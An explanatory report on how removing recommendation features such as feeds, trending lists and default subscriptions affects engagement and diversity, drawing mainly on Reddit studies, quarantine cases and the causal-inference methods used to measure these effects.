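# What happens to engagement and diversity when platforms remove algorithmic recommendations: evidence from Reddit and other platforms

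## Recommendation features, engagement and diversity: what is removed and what is measured

A recommendation feature is any part of an online platform that chooses items for a user who did not search for them or subscribe to their source. Examples include the column of videos beside the one now playing and the stream of posts that appears when someone opens a social network. Platforms sometimes remove these features, which lets researchers compare how people behave without the feature with how they behaved before, or with how people who still have it behave. Most of this research measures two outcomes, engagement and diversity. Engagement means measured use, such as time spent, visits, clicks, votes, comments or purchases. Diversity means the variety of what people see and use.

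Much of the evidence comes from Reddit, a discussion site where users post and comment in topic communities called subreddits, which are run by volunteer moderators. *News Feeds and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2022) reports more than 100,000 active subreddits. Most of the Reddit studies look at lists that are the same for everyone, whereas public debate about recommendation algorithms is mostly about personalized lists.

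### Kinds of recommendation feature

A personalised feed lists items in an order that depends on predictions from the user's own data. *Uncovering the Interaction Equation* (Habib, Stoldt and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, which starts with collaborative filtering. The platform represents each user as a string of numbers that summarises things like location and past actions, does the same for each item, and looks for users who resemble one another. The data can be laid out as a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Most cells are empty because most users have never seen most items, and the system predicts what belongs in them from the behaviour of similar users. A ranking step then puts the best candidates in order, and here the platform can add other aims, such as advertising revenue or deliberate variety. The system has very little data on new users,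 which is one reason platforms also keep cruder features.

A popularity feed ranks items by how many users engage with them and shows everyone the same or nearly the same list. A trending list is a short popularity feed that favours items that are gaining popularity, often topics or communities instead of single posts. Reddit added a trending list to its search bar in 2026, according to the company's changelogs collected in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026).

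Related-item links are chosen to match the item a person is viewing, such as threads similar to the one they are reading. Platforms often offer these links alongside other kinds of recommendations. *Recommendations*, a help page for a forum that runs on the Discourse software, lists related topics, which the software picks by analysing titles and text; suggested topics, which are random for guests and personalised for members; and two popularity lists.

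Default subscriptions are sources that the platform picks for people who have not picked any. Engadget's *Reddit mixes up its front page with new 'r/Popular' subreddit* (2017) recounts that Reddit's administrators once chose a set of subreddits to fill the front page for logged-out visitors, because the biggest communities had begun to crowd out new ones. The administrators selected these subreddits themselves, without using predictions.

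The baseline for all of these is the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts or communities a user follows, newest first. Because the user chose every source, it does not count as a recommendation feature.

When a platform removes a feature, it almost always replaces it with something else, so every measured effect is a comparison with that replacement. In May 2026, Reddit moved people who browse its app anonymously from the Popular feed to a general home feed. A study of that change could compare the two feeds but could not measure the effect of having no feed. The size of an effect can also depend heavily on the replacement. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that people spend 30 minutes a day with a personalised feed, 26 with a popularity feed and 20 with a chronological one. Removing the personalised feed would then reduce daily use by four minutes if the popularity feed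 replaced it, or by ten if the chronological feed did.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) tested personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify. Every user in the experiment saw a shelf labelled "Podcasts to Try" in the same position on the screen. Some got ten personalised picks, and the others got the ten podcasts most popular among users of their gender, age bracket and country. The experiment therefore compared personalisation with a popularity list that was already fairly well targeted. A comparison with an empty shelf would probably have shown a wider gap.

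Some of the best studies examine what happened when a platform added a feature. Their results show the effect of removing it only if people return to their old habits when the feature goes. They may not. For example, someone who joined a subreddit because a feed displayed it is still a member after the feed disappears.

### How a post reaches a Reddit user

The oldest way Reddit fills a user's home feed is by subscription, showing posts from the subreddits the user has joined. *What Is Reddit?*, a guide from the period when the feed relied entirely on subscriptions, notes that a user who unsubscribed from every subreddit would see an empty page.

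Users vote posts up or down, and Reddit's default ranking uses votes and age, favouring upvoted and newer posts. Under the site's guidelines, users should vote based on whether something contributes to the conversation and should not downvote it just because they disagree, though probably not everyone complies.

Reddit later added a machine-learning model. Habib and colleagues used the company's blog posts to reconstruct how "Best", the home feed's default sort, worked at the time of their study. The system considered only posts from the past 24 hours. A neural network estimated the probability that a user would view each post, vote on it, comment on it or join the subreddit it came from. A formula that Reddit has not published combined those probabilities into a score, and the feed ordered posts by a random draw in which higher-scoring posts were more likely to come first. The researchers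 also ran experiments to see which user actions changed the feed. Joining communities accounted for almost all of the personalisation on Reddit, while likes and watching videos accounted for most of it on YouTube. Because Reddit's home feed mostly reflected users' explicit choices, findings about YouTube's homepage are a poor guide to it.

In October 2026, Reddit announced that it would split its home feed into two tabs. *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the For You tab mixes communities the user has joined with recommended ones, while the Following tab leaves out the recommendations.

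The other big route is r/popular, a popularity feed that anyone can open without an account. It draws on nearly all subreddits except those for adult content and shows every visitor the same order. Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, saved its top 100 posts every two minutes for about eleven months. Posts stayed in the top 100 for about six hours on average. Reddit does not publish its ranking formula, but in an earlier version of the analysis, Chan and colleagues (2025) estimated how votes and age relate to a post's position. A post with twice as many votes in the last ten minutes as another had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later, while a post twice as old had 39% lower odds.

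A post's rank also affects how much activity it gets, which drops sharply below rank 80. Chan and colleagues matched similar posts and found that extra comments raised a post's rank and that a higher rank brought it more comments. This loop complicates studies of engagement on Reddit, because votes and comments are both the outcome researchers measure and an input to the ranking. A post that misses the feed loses the readers it would have had there, as well as the readers their votes would have attracted.

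The r/all feed resembled r/popular but had far fewer filters. TechRadar's *Reddit is closing down its unfiltered r/all page of trending posts* describes how Reddit removed links to r/all in 2026 but kept the feed on the site's old interface. The News tab, which Moehring studied, showed popular posts from a hand-picked set of news communities.

Finally, people reach subreddits through search, links from other sites, and reposts in other subreddits. These routes remain when a platform removes a feed, so a subreddit may not lose all the traffic the feed brought. For example, a reader who used to come across the subreddit through r/popular can still type its name.

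### Two opposed expectations

The pessimistic view is that personalised recommendations narrow what people see. The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for this in 2011, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had raised a similar worry a decade earlier. According to this view, a system shows someone more of what they have already clicked on. They click again, partly from interest and partly because little else is on the screen, and the system then recommends still more of the same. The range of what they see shrinks, although they never asked for this and have no easy way of noticing what is missing. If this is right, removing a personalised feed should broaden what each user sees.

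Platforms make a plausible case that recommendations widen what people see, since nobody can subscribe to a community they have never heard of. Reddit says its For You feed shows people communities and conversations "you might not otherwise come across". In a second statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Is Getting a 'For You' Feed* (2026), the company promises discovery of "something novel and relevant". Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, argued in *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*, a post from December 2025, that the popularity feed, r/popular, is itself narrow. He said it shows what the most active users like rather than what most users like, and so gives newcomers a false impression that Reddit has a single culture. On this view, removing personalised recommendations leaves people with the few sources they already knew, or with whatever is popular.

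Reddit has offered some evidence that recommendations help people discover communities. When it launched a personalised Discover tab in 2022, it reported that one in five people in its tests had joined at least one new community because of the tab, according to 9to5Mac. The figure comes without a comparison group, so some of those people might have joined a new community anyway. A new community can also cover a familiar subject. The tab offered other sports content to people who looked at football, and Oberoi's example of the For You feed is a reader of r/Android who gets posts from r/Apple, which also covers phones.

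Much of the disagreement over whether recommendations help users discover new things or keep them in filter bubbles comes from whether diversity is measured by communities or by topics. Both accounts can be true of the same user, who may visit more communities but see a narrower range of topics.

Besides filter bubbles, Holtz and colleagues consider the worry that recommendations may send everyone to the same few items, making popular items even more popular. This worry concerns users as a whole, and it can be borne out even if each individual discovers new things. It also applies naturally to popularity feeds, since a list that is identical for everyone can concentrate attention on the same items but cannot show different users different content. r/popular therefore provides little direct evidence on whether personalised feeds create filter bubbles. Moehring was interested in the News tab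 as a possible remedy for them.

### Measuring engagement

A reported rise in engagement means little unless the measure is specified, because time spent, clicks and comments record different acts and can easily move in different directions. When a feed displays whole posts, people can read without clicking, so time can rise while clicks fall. When a feed is full of misleading headlines, clicks can rise while time falls, because people click, look and leave. Worse recommendations can also increase time if users have to scroll further to find anything they want. Commenting takes more effort than reading or clicking and depends on having something to say, so a change that brings in many casual readers may raise visits a lot but barely change the number of comments.

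It also matters what the platform built the feature to increase. Habib and colleagues describe YouTube's recommender as relying on watch time, while Reddit's appears to rely on explicit actions such as votes, comments and subscriptions. Removing a feature will most likely lower the measure it was predicting, so a researcher who looks only at that measure will overestimate how much people miss the feature.

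An average can also hide opposite effects on different users. In the Spotify experiment, personalised recommendations raised the average number of podcast streams per user, but nearly all of the gain came from people who would otherwise have streamed no podcasts. Those who would have listened anyway streamed about 0.08 fewer podcasts each.

Moehring also uses votes as a rough measure of quality, to separate comments that a community valued from those it did not. This distinction matters because a feed may well fill a discussion with comments that the community does not value.

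### Measuring diversity

Individual diversity is how varied one user's consumption is across topics, sources or communities. Aggregate diversity is how evenly all users' combined consumption is spread across the available items. Researchers measure both with the same few formulas. Let $p_i$ be the share of reading that goes to community $i$, out of $n$ communities, with the shares adding up to 1.

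Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where a community with a share of zero adds nothing. The unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when all the reading goes to one community and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 n$, when every community gets an equal share. A handy translation is that $2^H$ gives the number of equally read communities that would produce the same score, so 2 bits correspond to four communities. Holtz and colleagues use the natural logarithm, which makes every value smaller by a factor of about 0.69 and leaves percentage changes alone.

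The Herfindahl index, which economists borrowed from the study of market concentration, is the sum of squared shares:

$$\mathit{HHI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^2$$

This concentration measure equals the chance that two randomly drawn visits went to the same community. It runs from $1/n$ to 1, where $n$ is the number of communities, and a higher value means less diversity.

The Gini coefficient is best known as a measure of income inequality. With the shares in order from smallest to largest,

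$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,p_i}{n} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly consumption is spread across communities. It is 0 when every community gets the same share and close to 1 when a few get almost everything. It summarises the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of all consumption that goes to the least popular 10% of communities, the least popular 20%, and so on.

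Individual and aggregate diversity need to be measured separately because one can rise while the other falls. In an invented example adapted from one in Holtz and colleagues, the first of four users reads only community A, the second only B, the third only C and the fourth only D. Each user's entropy is 0 bits, but their pooled reading is divided equally among four communities, so its entropy is 2 bits. If a recommendation feature then leads all four users to split their reading equally between A and B, each user's entropy rises to 1 bit and the pooled entropy falls to 1 bit.

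| Measure | One user, before | One user, after | All users, before | All users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Herfindahl index | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Gini coefficient (four communities) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Individual diversity rose because every user now reads more broadly, but aggregate diversity fell because C and D have no readers left. Removing the recommendations in this example would reverse both effects, so each person would read more narrowly while reading across the site became more varied.

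When all users read the same amount, the entropy of the pool equals the average entropy of the individuals plus a term for how much the individuals differ from one another. Before the feature, the average individual entropy was 0 and the difference term was 2, giving a pooled entropy of 2. Afterwards, they were 1 and 0, giving a pooled entropy of 1. A recommender can therefore raise individual diversity while lowering pooled diversity, or do the reverse. On Spotify, Holtz and colleagues found that listeners given personalised recommendations each heard a narrower range but were more varied as a group.

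Measured diversity depends partly on how active a user is. A user who leaves one comment has an entropy of 0 however wide their interests are, and a user who leaves two cannot score above 1 bit, so anything that makes people more active will tend to raise measured diversity by itself. Holtz and colleagues had a similar problem, because people who streamed nothing scored 0 and the personalised picks turned many of them into listeners. To avoid this, they compared only users who had streamed at least one podcast. But the recommendations had influenced who was in that comparison, so the researchers decline to call the individual result causal.

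The choice of categories matters just as much. Holtz and colleagues sorted podcasts into thirteen categories, and Moehring sorted news subreddits into eight. The reader who goes from r/Android to r/Apple has a more diverse reading history if one counts subreddits, but not if one counts subjects. The Gini coefficient similarly depends on which communities are included. In the example it rises from 0 to 0.5, but a researcher who counted only communities with at least one reader would drop C and D and report perfect equality.

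Finally, studies differ in whether they measure the diversity of exposure, consumption or contribution. Exposure is what a platform puts on the screen, consumption is what people open, read or play, and contribution is what they write. Habib and colleagues measured exposure by recording which posts appeared on homepages. Spotify's streams are a measure of consumption. Moehring had to use comments, which are contributions, because the public Reddit data contain what people posted but not what they viewed. Changing a feed changes exposure almost by definition, but it changes consumption only if people take up what they now see. Comments may not reflect consumption either, since someone may read twenty subreddits for years and comment in one. The filter bubble argument is about what people see, so a study of Reddit comments can provide only indirect evidence about it.

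## How studies separate the effect of a removal from everything else

Comparing users' activity in the month before a removal with their activity in the month after doesn't isolate the removal's effect, because the two months would have differed anyway. Students go back to university, an election comes closer, or the platform grows or ages. Platforms also choose when to act, often in response to something unusual. If a company stops promoting a community just after a scandal has drawn many visitors to it, the number of visitors would probably have fallen without any intervention.

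A researcher needs to know what the same users would have done over the same period if the feature had stayed. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so the designs below estimate it in different ways.

Counting clicks on a recommendation feature before its removal overstates the feature's effect, because users might well have found some of the same items without it. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of a shopper who is looking at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended winter hat. The shopper might well have searched for a hat anyway.

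### Randomised experiments

In a randomised experiment, the platform picks users by lottery, removes the feature for some and leaves it in place for the rest. The estimate is the difference between the two averages:

$$\hat{\tau} = \bar{Y}_{\text{removed}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{kept}}$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, such as minutes of use per day. The lottery makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, and seasons and news affect both equally. To check that the lottery worked, researchers compare the groups' behaviour before the experiment, which should differ only by chance. They also check that similar shares of both groups stayed to the end. If the people who loved a feed quit the platform when they lost it, the remaining users will look as though they hardly missed it.

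Users in a randomised experiment can still affect each other. On a discussion site, people who lose a feed may write fewer comments, which leaves people who kept it with fewer comments to answer. A platform can reduce this problem by randomising whole regions or communities, but it has far fewer units to compare. A small experiment can also miss what would happen if everyone lost the feature, because people who write posts have little reason to adapt when only 1% of their readers are affected.

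Usually only the platform can run such a test, which is the main obstacle for outside researchers. Most of the Reddit studies therefore use changes that the company made for its own reasons.

### Difference-in-differences

When a change affects one group and spares another, researchers can use the second group to estimate what would have happened to the first. They take the change in the affected group and subtract the change in the unaffected one:

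$$\hat{\tau} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{affected, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{affected, before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{unaffected, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{unaffected, before}})$$

Suppose a platform removes a feed from its Android app but keeps it on iPhones. The numbers below are invented and show comments per user per month.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android (loses the feed) | 10 | 7 | −3 |
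| iPhone (keeps the feed) | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −2 |

A before-and-after comparison of Android users would attribute a loss of three comments to the removal. Comparing Android users with iPhone users after the removal would give a loss of four, but part of that gap existed beforehand because iPhone users already wrote more. Difference-in-differences assumes that without the removal, Android users would have lost one comment, as iPhone users did, and would have written nine. They wrote seven, so the estimated effect is −2 comments.

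With many users and months, researchers usually get the same quantity from a regression:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \tau\,(\text{Affected}_i \times \text{After}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is what stays constant about user $i$, $\lambda_t$ is what affects every user in month $t$, $\tau$ is the effect and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise. Moehring used this equation for Reddit's News tab, with iPhone users as the affected group because they gained a feed that Android users did not.

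The main assumption, parallel trends, is that without the removal the two groups' averages would have changed by the same amount. The groups may start at different levels. The method also assumes that the removal had no effect before it happened and did not affect the comparison group.

Researchers can't test the parallel trends assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened if the platform had kept the feature. They can check whether the groups moved together before the removal, usually by plotting the gap between them month by month. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, recommend such plots but warn against relying on them. In one of their examples, boys and girls grow at similar rates until about 13 and then diverge, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that bar mitzvahs, which boys have at 13, make them taller.

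The check can also easily miss a real drift. Suppose a removal has no effect, but the two groups have been drifting apart at a steady rate slow enough that the check would detect it only half the time. If the estimates before and after the removal are equally precise, the study will then find a statistically significant effect half the time, ten times the usual 5% false-alarm rate.

Roth and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report how large a violation of parallel trends would overturn their result. In the device example, suppose the gap between Android and iPhone users had never changed by more than half a comment from one month to the next before the removal. If the removal had no effect, an estimate of −2 would mean that something else changed the gap by two comments in the month of the removal, four times the largest earlier change. Accounting for sampling error would lower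 that multiple. How reassuring it is depends on what else happened that month.

The estimate also depends on whether trends are assumed to be parallel in numbers of comments or in percentages, since they will generally not be parallel in both. iPhone users lost one comment in twelve. The same proportional loss would have taken Android users from 10 comments to about 9.2, making the effect about −2.2 instead of −2. The two estimates are close because the groups started at similar levels. If Android users had started at two comments a month, a loss of one would have been half their activity, and the choice of scale would have mattered a great deal.

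### What happens if users switch devices

Now suppose that each device has 1,000 users and that 100 of the Android users move to iPhones to keep the feed. Few people would buy a phone for this, but many own both an Android phone and an iPad. After moving, each of them writes nine comments, as they would have on Android with the feed.

If the researcher counts comments by the device they came from and divides by the original 1,000 users, Android drops to 6.3 comments per user (900 people writing seven each) and iPhone rises from 11 to 11.9. The estimate becomes −3.7 minus −0.1, or −3.6. This is nearly twice as large as before, even though the 100 switchers lost nothing, because their comments are counted twice, as a loss on Android and as a gain in the comparison group.

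Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, gives the general rule:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{total effect on the affected group} - \text{average spillover on the comparison group}$$

In the example, Android activity is 2.7 comments below the nine it would have reached, and the spillover raises iPhone activity by 0.9, so the estimate is −2.7 − 0.9 = −3.6. The estimate exaggerates the effect when the spillover goes in the opposite direction, as it does here, and understates it when the two go in the same direction. Understatement could easily happen on a discussion site. If iPhone users have fewer Android comments to answer and their activity drops to 10.5 comments, the estimate shrinks to −1.5.

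| Invented scenario | Android change | iPhone change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| 100 switch, comments counted by device | −3.7 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| 100 switch, people kept in their original group | −2.8 | −1 | −1.8 |
| Nobody switches, iPhone users have less to answer | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The best way to handle switching is to track people over time and keep them in the group they belonged to before the removal. This gives −1.8, which is the correct average for everyone who started on Android, including those who avoided the loss. Moehring had to infer which device people used from their posts, but argues that switching for unrelated reasons would most likely pull the estimates towards zero.

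Spillovers between communities are harder to fix this way. Butts suggests comparing affected units only with units too distant, socially or geographically, for the change to reach them. On Reddit, that could mean dropping subreddits that share many members with the affected one from the comparison group. Those subreddits are often the most similar ones, though, so dropping them may reduce the spillover but make the parallel trends assumption less believable.

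### A trend that looked like an effect

An existing trend can be misleading even with a comparison group, as a study of a different kind of event shows. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, asked whether people stopped posting questions on Reddit once a chatbot could answer them. Earlier estimates of ChatGPT's effect on online help-seeking ranged from a 25% fall to no fall.

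Ibrahim and Zaki compared several kinds of subreddit with 90 hobby subreddits, such as r/knitting, where a chatbot is a poor substitute. They used the difference-in-differences regression above, with the logarithm of monthly posts as the outcome. To control for seasonal swings, they compared December 2021 through May 2022 with the same months a year later, after ChatGPT's release.

Posts to six "curiosity" subreddits, including r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby subreddits, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The result also made sense, because people use these subreddits to ask the kind of question that a chatbot answers well.

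The researchers then ran the same analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT's release. The estimate for curiosity subreddits was negative every time and averaged about −18%. These communities had been shrinking at that rate, relative to the hobby subreddits, for at least five years, and the fall after ChatGPT's release almost exactly matched that trend.

ChatGPT may still have affected these communities, because the researchers calculated that their study could detect an effect only if the decline sped up by about nine percentage points. But a reader who saw only the 18.3% figure and its p-value would have blamed ChatGPT for a decline that began years earlier.

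For subreddits that offer practical information, the estimates for the earlier dates averaged close to zero, which makes their result much easier to trust. Posts in these subreddits rose by an estimated 5.1%, and the confidence interval ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%.

Studies of removals can also mistake an existing decline for an effect of the removal, since a platform may well remove a feature because people are losing interest in it. Rerunning the analysis at earlier dates is an easy check when the data go back far enough, and it matters most for results that people would have expected, such as the decline in curiosity.

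### Interrupted time series

Sometimes there is no comparison group, for example because a platform removes a feature for everyone on the same day. Researchers can then extend the earlier trend past the removal and measure how far the actual figures depart from it:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2\,\text{After}_t + \beta_3\,(t - t^*)\,\text{After}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The removal happens at time $t^*$. The slope of the trend before the removal is $\beta_1$, the sudden jump at the removal is $\beta_2$, and the change in slope afterwards is $\beta_3$.

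If comments per Android user had been 13, 12, 11 and 10 in the four months before the removal, continuing the trend would give 9 for the next month. If the actual number were 7, the estimated jump would be −2. Comparing 7 with the average of the earlier months, 11.5, would give −4.5 instead.

This works only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else happened at $t^*$. A straight line fitted to a few months of data is weak evidence that the trend would have continued. Successive months also resemble each other, so a regression that treats them as independent will make the result look more certain than it is.

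Researchers can test the method on dates when nothing happened, or on series that the event should not have affected. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) used the second kind of test to study two communities that Reddit had cut off from promotion. For each community, the researchers ran the same regression on 100 other subreddits and checked whether the community's drop was extreme by comparison.

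### Synthetic and Bayesian structural controls

A single affected community may have no natural twin, but a mixture of other communities may track it well. The synthetic control method chooses weights $w_j$ so that the weighted combination of unaffected series $X_j$ matches the affected series before the removal. The estimated effect at each later date is the gap between them:

$$\hat{\tau}_t = Y_t - \sum_j w_j X_{jt}$$

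A Bayesian structural time-series model combines this idea with the series' own past. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, developed a widely applicable version at Google. In simplified form,

$$Y_t = \mu_t + \gamma_t + \sum_j \beta_j X_{jt} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\mu_t$ is a trend that can drift over time, $\gamma_t$ is a seasonal pattern and the $\beta_j$ are the weights on the control series. The researcher fits the model to the period before the event and uses it to simulate many possible versions of what would have followed. Subtracting these from the actual series gives a range of plausible effects, which widens as the prediction reaches further ahead.

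Both methods assume that the event did not affect the control series and that, without the event, the relationship between the control and affected series would have stayed the same. A good fit before the event is necessary but does not guarantee that the second assumption holds.

Brodersen and colleagues checked their model against a randomised experiment in which an advertiser ran a campaign in 95 of 190 US market areas. Comparing the areas with and without advertisements gave an estimated gain of 84,700 clicks. When the researchers discarded the areas without advertisements and used only Google search volumes for related terms as controls, the model estimated a gain of 85,900 clicks. They also applied the model to the areas without advertisements, where there should have been no effect, and it estimated a gain of 2%, with an interval from −6% to 10%.

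This result is impressive, but it comes from one campaign with a large effect, about 21%. In the researchers' simulations, the model missed gains of 1% or less about 90% of the time. Removing a minor feed could easily have an effect that small.

*Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) points out that spillovers can bias synthetic control estimates much more than difference-in-differences estimates if they affect the most heavily weighted controls. This seems quite likely on Reddit, where the subreddits that best track an affected community may do so because they share its members.

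### Cutoffs and traffic shocks

Regression discontinuity takes advantage of rules with a sharp cutoff. Imagine that a platform stops recommending subreddits with fewer than 1,000 members. A subreddit with 995 members is probably much like one with 1,005, so a sudden difference in activity at the cutoff is likely to come from the recommendations. The effect of losing them is

$$\tau = \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid x] - \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid x]$$

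where $x$ is the number of members and $c$ is the cutoff. In practice, researchers fit a line on each side and measure the gap where the lines meet the cutoff.

The comparison fails if communities can control which side of the cutoff they fall on. Moderators who know the rule might recruit a few friends to get past 1,000 members, and the most determined moderators probably run more active communities anyway. Unusually many subreddits just above the cutoff would be a warning sign. Researchers also check that earlier activity does not jump at the cutoff and that they find no effect at made-up cutoffs such as 900. Even a result that passes these checks applies only to subreddits with about 1,000 members, and may not hold for one with a million.

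Sharma and colleagues used another approach, called an instrumental variable, in their study of Amazon. They looked for sudden surges of visitors to one product while direct traffic to the products recommended beside it stayed flat. The share of extra visitors who click because of the recommendation is then

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta\,\text{clicks on the recommendation}}{\Delta\,\text{visits to the first product}}$$

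Flat direct traffic suggests that interest in the recommended product has not risen for some other reason. The result applies to people who arrive in surges, and they may browse differently from regular shoppers.

### Threats that recur

Platforms rarely change one thing at a time. When Reddit quarantines a subreddit, it removes the community from feeds and search and shows visitors a warning page. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these two changes. To do so, they would need communities that received only one of the changes.

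Data on more users does not solve this problem. If a bug appears in the Android app in the month a feed disappears, it affects every Android user in the study, whether there are a hundred or a million. Moehring limited the main analysis to the six months after the News tab's launch partly because Reddit kept updating its apps.

**Anticipation.** If a platform announces a removal in advance, people may react before it happens. Suppose some Android users in the device example leave in protest at the announcement, so that average comments fall from 10 to 9 in the month before the removal. A researcher who uses that month as the baseline will estimate an effect of −1 instead of −2. Using a baseline from before the announcement avoids this, but the estimate then includes the effects of both the announcement and the removal.

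People complain about a change, try the replacement and then often settle back into their habits, so the first weeks can be a poor guide to the lasting effect. Ideally, researchers should report results month by month. Over longer periods, however, communities diverge for unrelated reasons, which makes the effect of the change harder to isolate. Ibrahim and Zaki also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25 and found a 24% rise in posts to informational subreddits. They did not attribute the rise to ChatGPT, partly because Google had meanwhile signed a licensing deal with Reddit and added AI summaries to its search results.

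Some platforms let people turn off personalised recommendations. People who do so may be trying to spend less time on their phones, in which case their use would have fallen anyway. Difference-in-differences can account for lasting differences between people, but not for people turning recommendations off because their habits are already changing.

A better approach is to offer a random group the option to turn recommendations off, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. If the offer reduces average use by one minute a day and 5% of people take it, their use falls by an average of 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 minutes a day. This calculation assumes the offer did not affect anyone else.

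Public Reddit data don't include reading. If a removal halved reading time but didn't change how much the small group of regular commenters wrote, a study of comments would find no effect. Post counts are also becoming a less reliable measure of human activity. Ibrahim and Zaki used AI-detection software on 274,411 posts and estimated that the AI-written share had risen by two to three percentage points more in informational subreddits than in hobby ones.

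## Reddit communities cut off from promotion: quarantines and the default list

Reddit has sometimes stopped promoting a community while leaving it open to anyone who wants to post there. Since 2015 it has done this by "quarantining" communities it considers offensive. Until 2017 it could also drop a subreddit from the default list, the communities to which it automatically subscribed new users. Because existing members could carry on much as before, these cases give some idea of how much a community relies on promotion to recruit new members.

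### What a quarantine does

Under the original 2015 rules, described in Vice's *Reddit is planning to quarantine its most toxic communities*, a quarantined subreddit could not earn revenue or use custom images. Only registered users who had a verified email address and had opted in could see it.

Reddit revised its quarantine rules in September 2018, and Boing Boing's *Reddit 'quarantines' white supremacist, incel, holocaust denier, and other gross subreddits* (2018) quotes the announcement. Reddit removes a quarantined community from search, recommendations and every feed that isn't based on subscriptions, including r/popular. The community still generates no revenue, so it carries no advertising. People who type its address or follow a link to it see a warning page and must choose to continue. Reddit may also limit sharing and crossposting (reposting something from one subreddit in another).

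A quarantine removes more than recommendation features. Copland (2020) points out in *Reddit quarantined* that the community's posts also disappear from its existing subscribers' feeds. Subscribers have to notice the change, find the subreddit and opt back in.

A quarantine is also a public reprimand. Reddit told the moderators of one quarantined community that they could appeal after showing at least a month of stricter moderation, and some members took the quarantine as a sign that a ban would follow. People who expect their community to close may well leave early, whether or not any feed still shows it. A study of a quarantine therefore measures the loss of promotion together with all these other effects.

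### The fall in newcomers

Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied two of the largest quarantined communities. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum with more than 250,000 subscribers, on 28 September 2018. It quarantined r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum with more than 750,000 subscribers, on 26 June 2019. The second quarantine followed threats against the police, according to *Reddit Quarantines Pro-Trump Message Board, Citing Threats to Police Officers* (Kelleher, 2019).

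The researchers collected every available post and comment from 180 days before each quarantine to 180 days after. This gave them about 244,000 contributions from r/TheRedPill and 10.8 million from r/The_Donald, which they grouped into ten-day periods. They counted someone as a new user the first time that person posted or commented, and used an initial 30 days to identify people who were already active. This method leaves out people who only read, and it could count someone returning after a long silence as new.

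In an interrupted time series analysis, the number of new users fell suddenly at the quarantine, by 79.5% in r/TheRedPill and 58% in r/The_Donald, compared with the levels projected from earlier trends. The researchers had thought the publicity might attract curious visitors, but any who came were too few to offset the drop.

The number of newcomers also fell in most of the comparison communities, which complicates these figures. For each quarantined subreddit, the researchers had chosen the 100 subreddits with the highest proportion of members who also posted in the quarantined one. The falls in r/TheRedPill and r/The_Donald were extreme by comparison, but the fall was also statistically significant in 89 of the 100 subreddits chosen for r/TheRedPill and 63 of the 100 chosen for r/The_Donald. The average falls in the two sets were about 32% and 41%, but the paper attributes both averages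 to r/The_Donald's set, apparently by mistake, so it is unclear which average belongs to which set.

If something else was reducing the number of newcomers across Reddit, the headline figures overstate the quarantines' effect. r/The_Donald received about 42% of the newcomers its trend predicted, while the comparison communities received between 59% and 68%. Relative to those communities, r/The_Donald lost roughly 29% to 39% of its newcomers. The same rough calculation for r/TheRedPill gives a loss of 65% to 70%.

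Chandrasekharan and colleagues think instead that the quarantines probably reduced activity in related communities too. Someone who never discovers r/The_Donald is also less likely to move on to r/AskThe_Donald. In that case the original figures are closer to the truth. The data don't show which explanation is right, because the researchers deliberately chose comparison communities that shared members with the quarantined ones, and such communities are the most exposed to spillovers. But even the lower estimates are large.

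### What happened to existing members

Total posts and comments fell by 52% in r/TheRedPill but rose by nearly 4% in r/The_Donald, which was not unusual among its comparison communities. The other studies' estimates of how much activity fell also differ, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Community | What it compares | Change in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues | r/TheRedPill | Level at the quarantine with the earlier trend | −52% |
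| Copland | r/TheRedPill | Two months before with two months after | −52% |
| Copland | r/Braincels | Two months before with two months after | −48% |
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues | r/The_Donald | Level at the quarantine with the earlier trend | +4% |
| Trujillo and Cresci (2022), in *Make Reddit Great Again* | r/The_Donald | Average comments over 30 weeks with a forecast | −11% |

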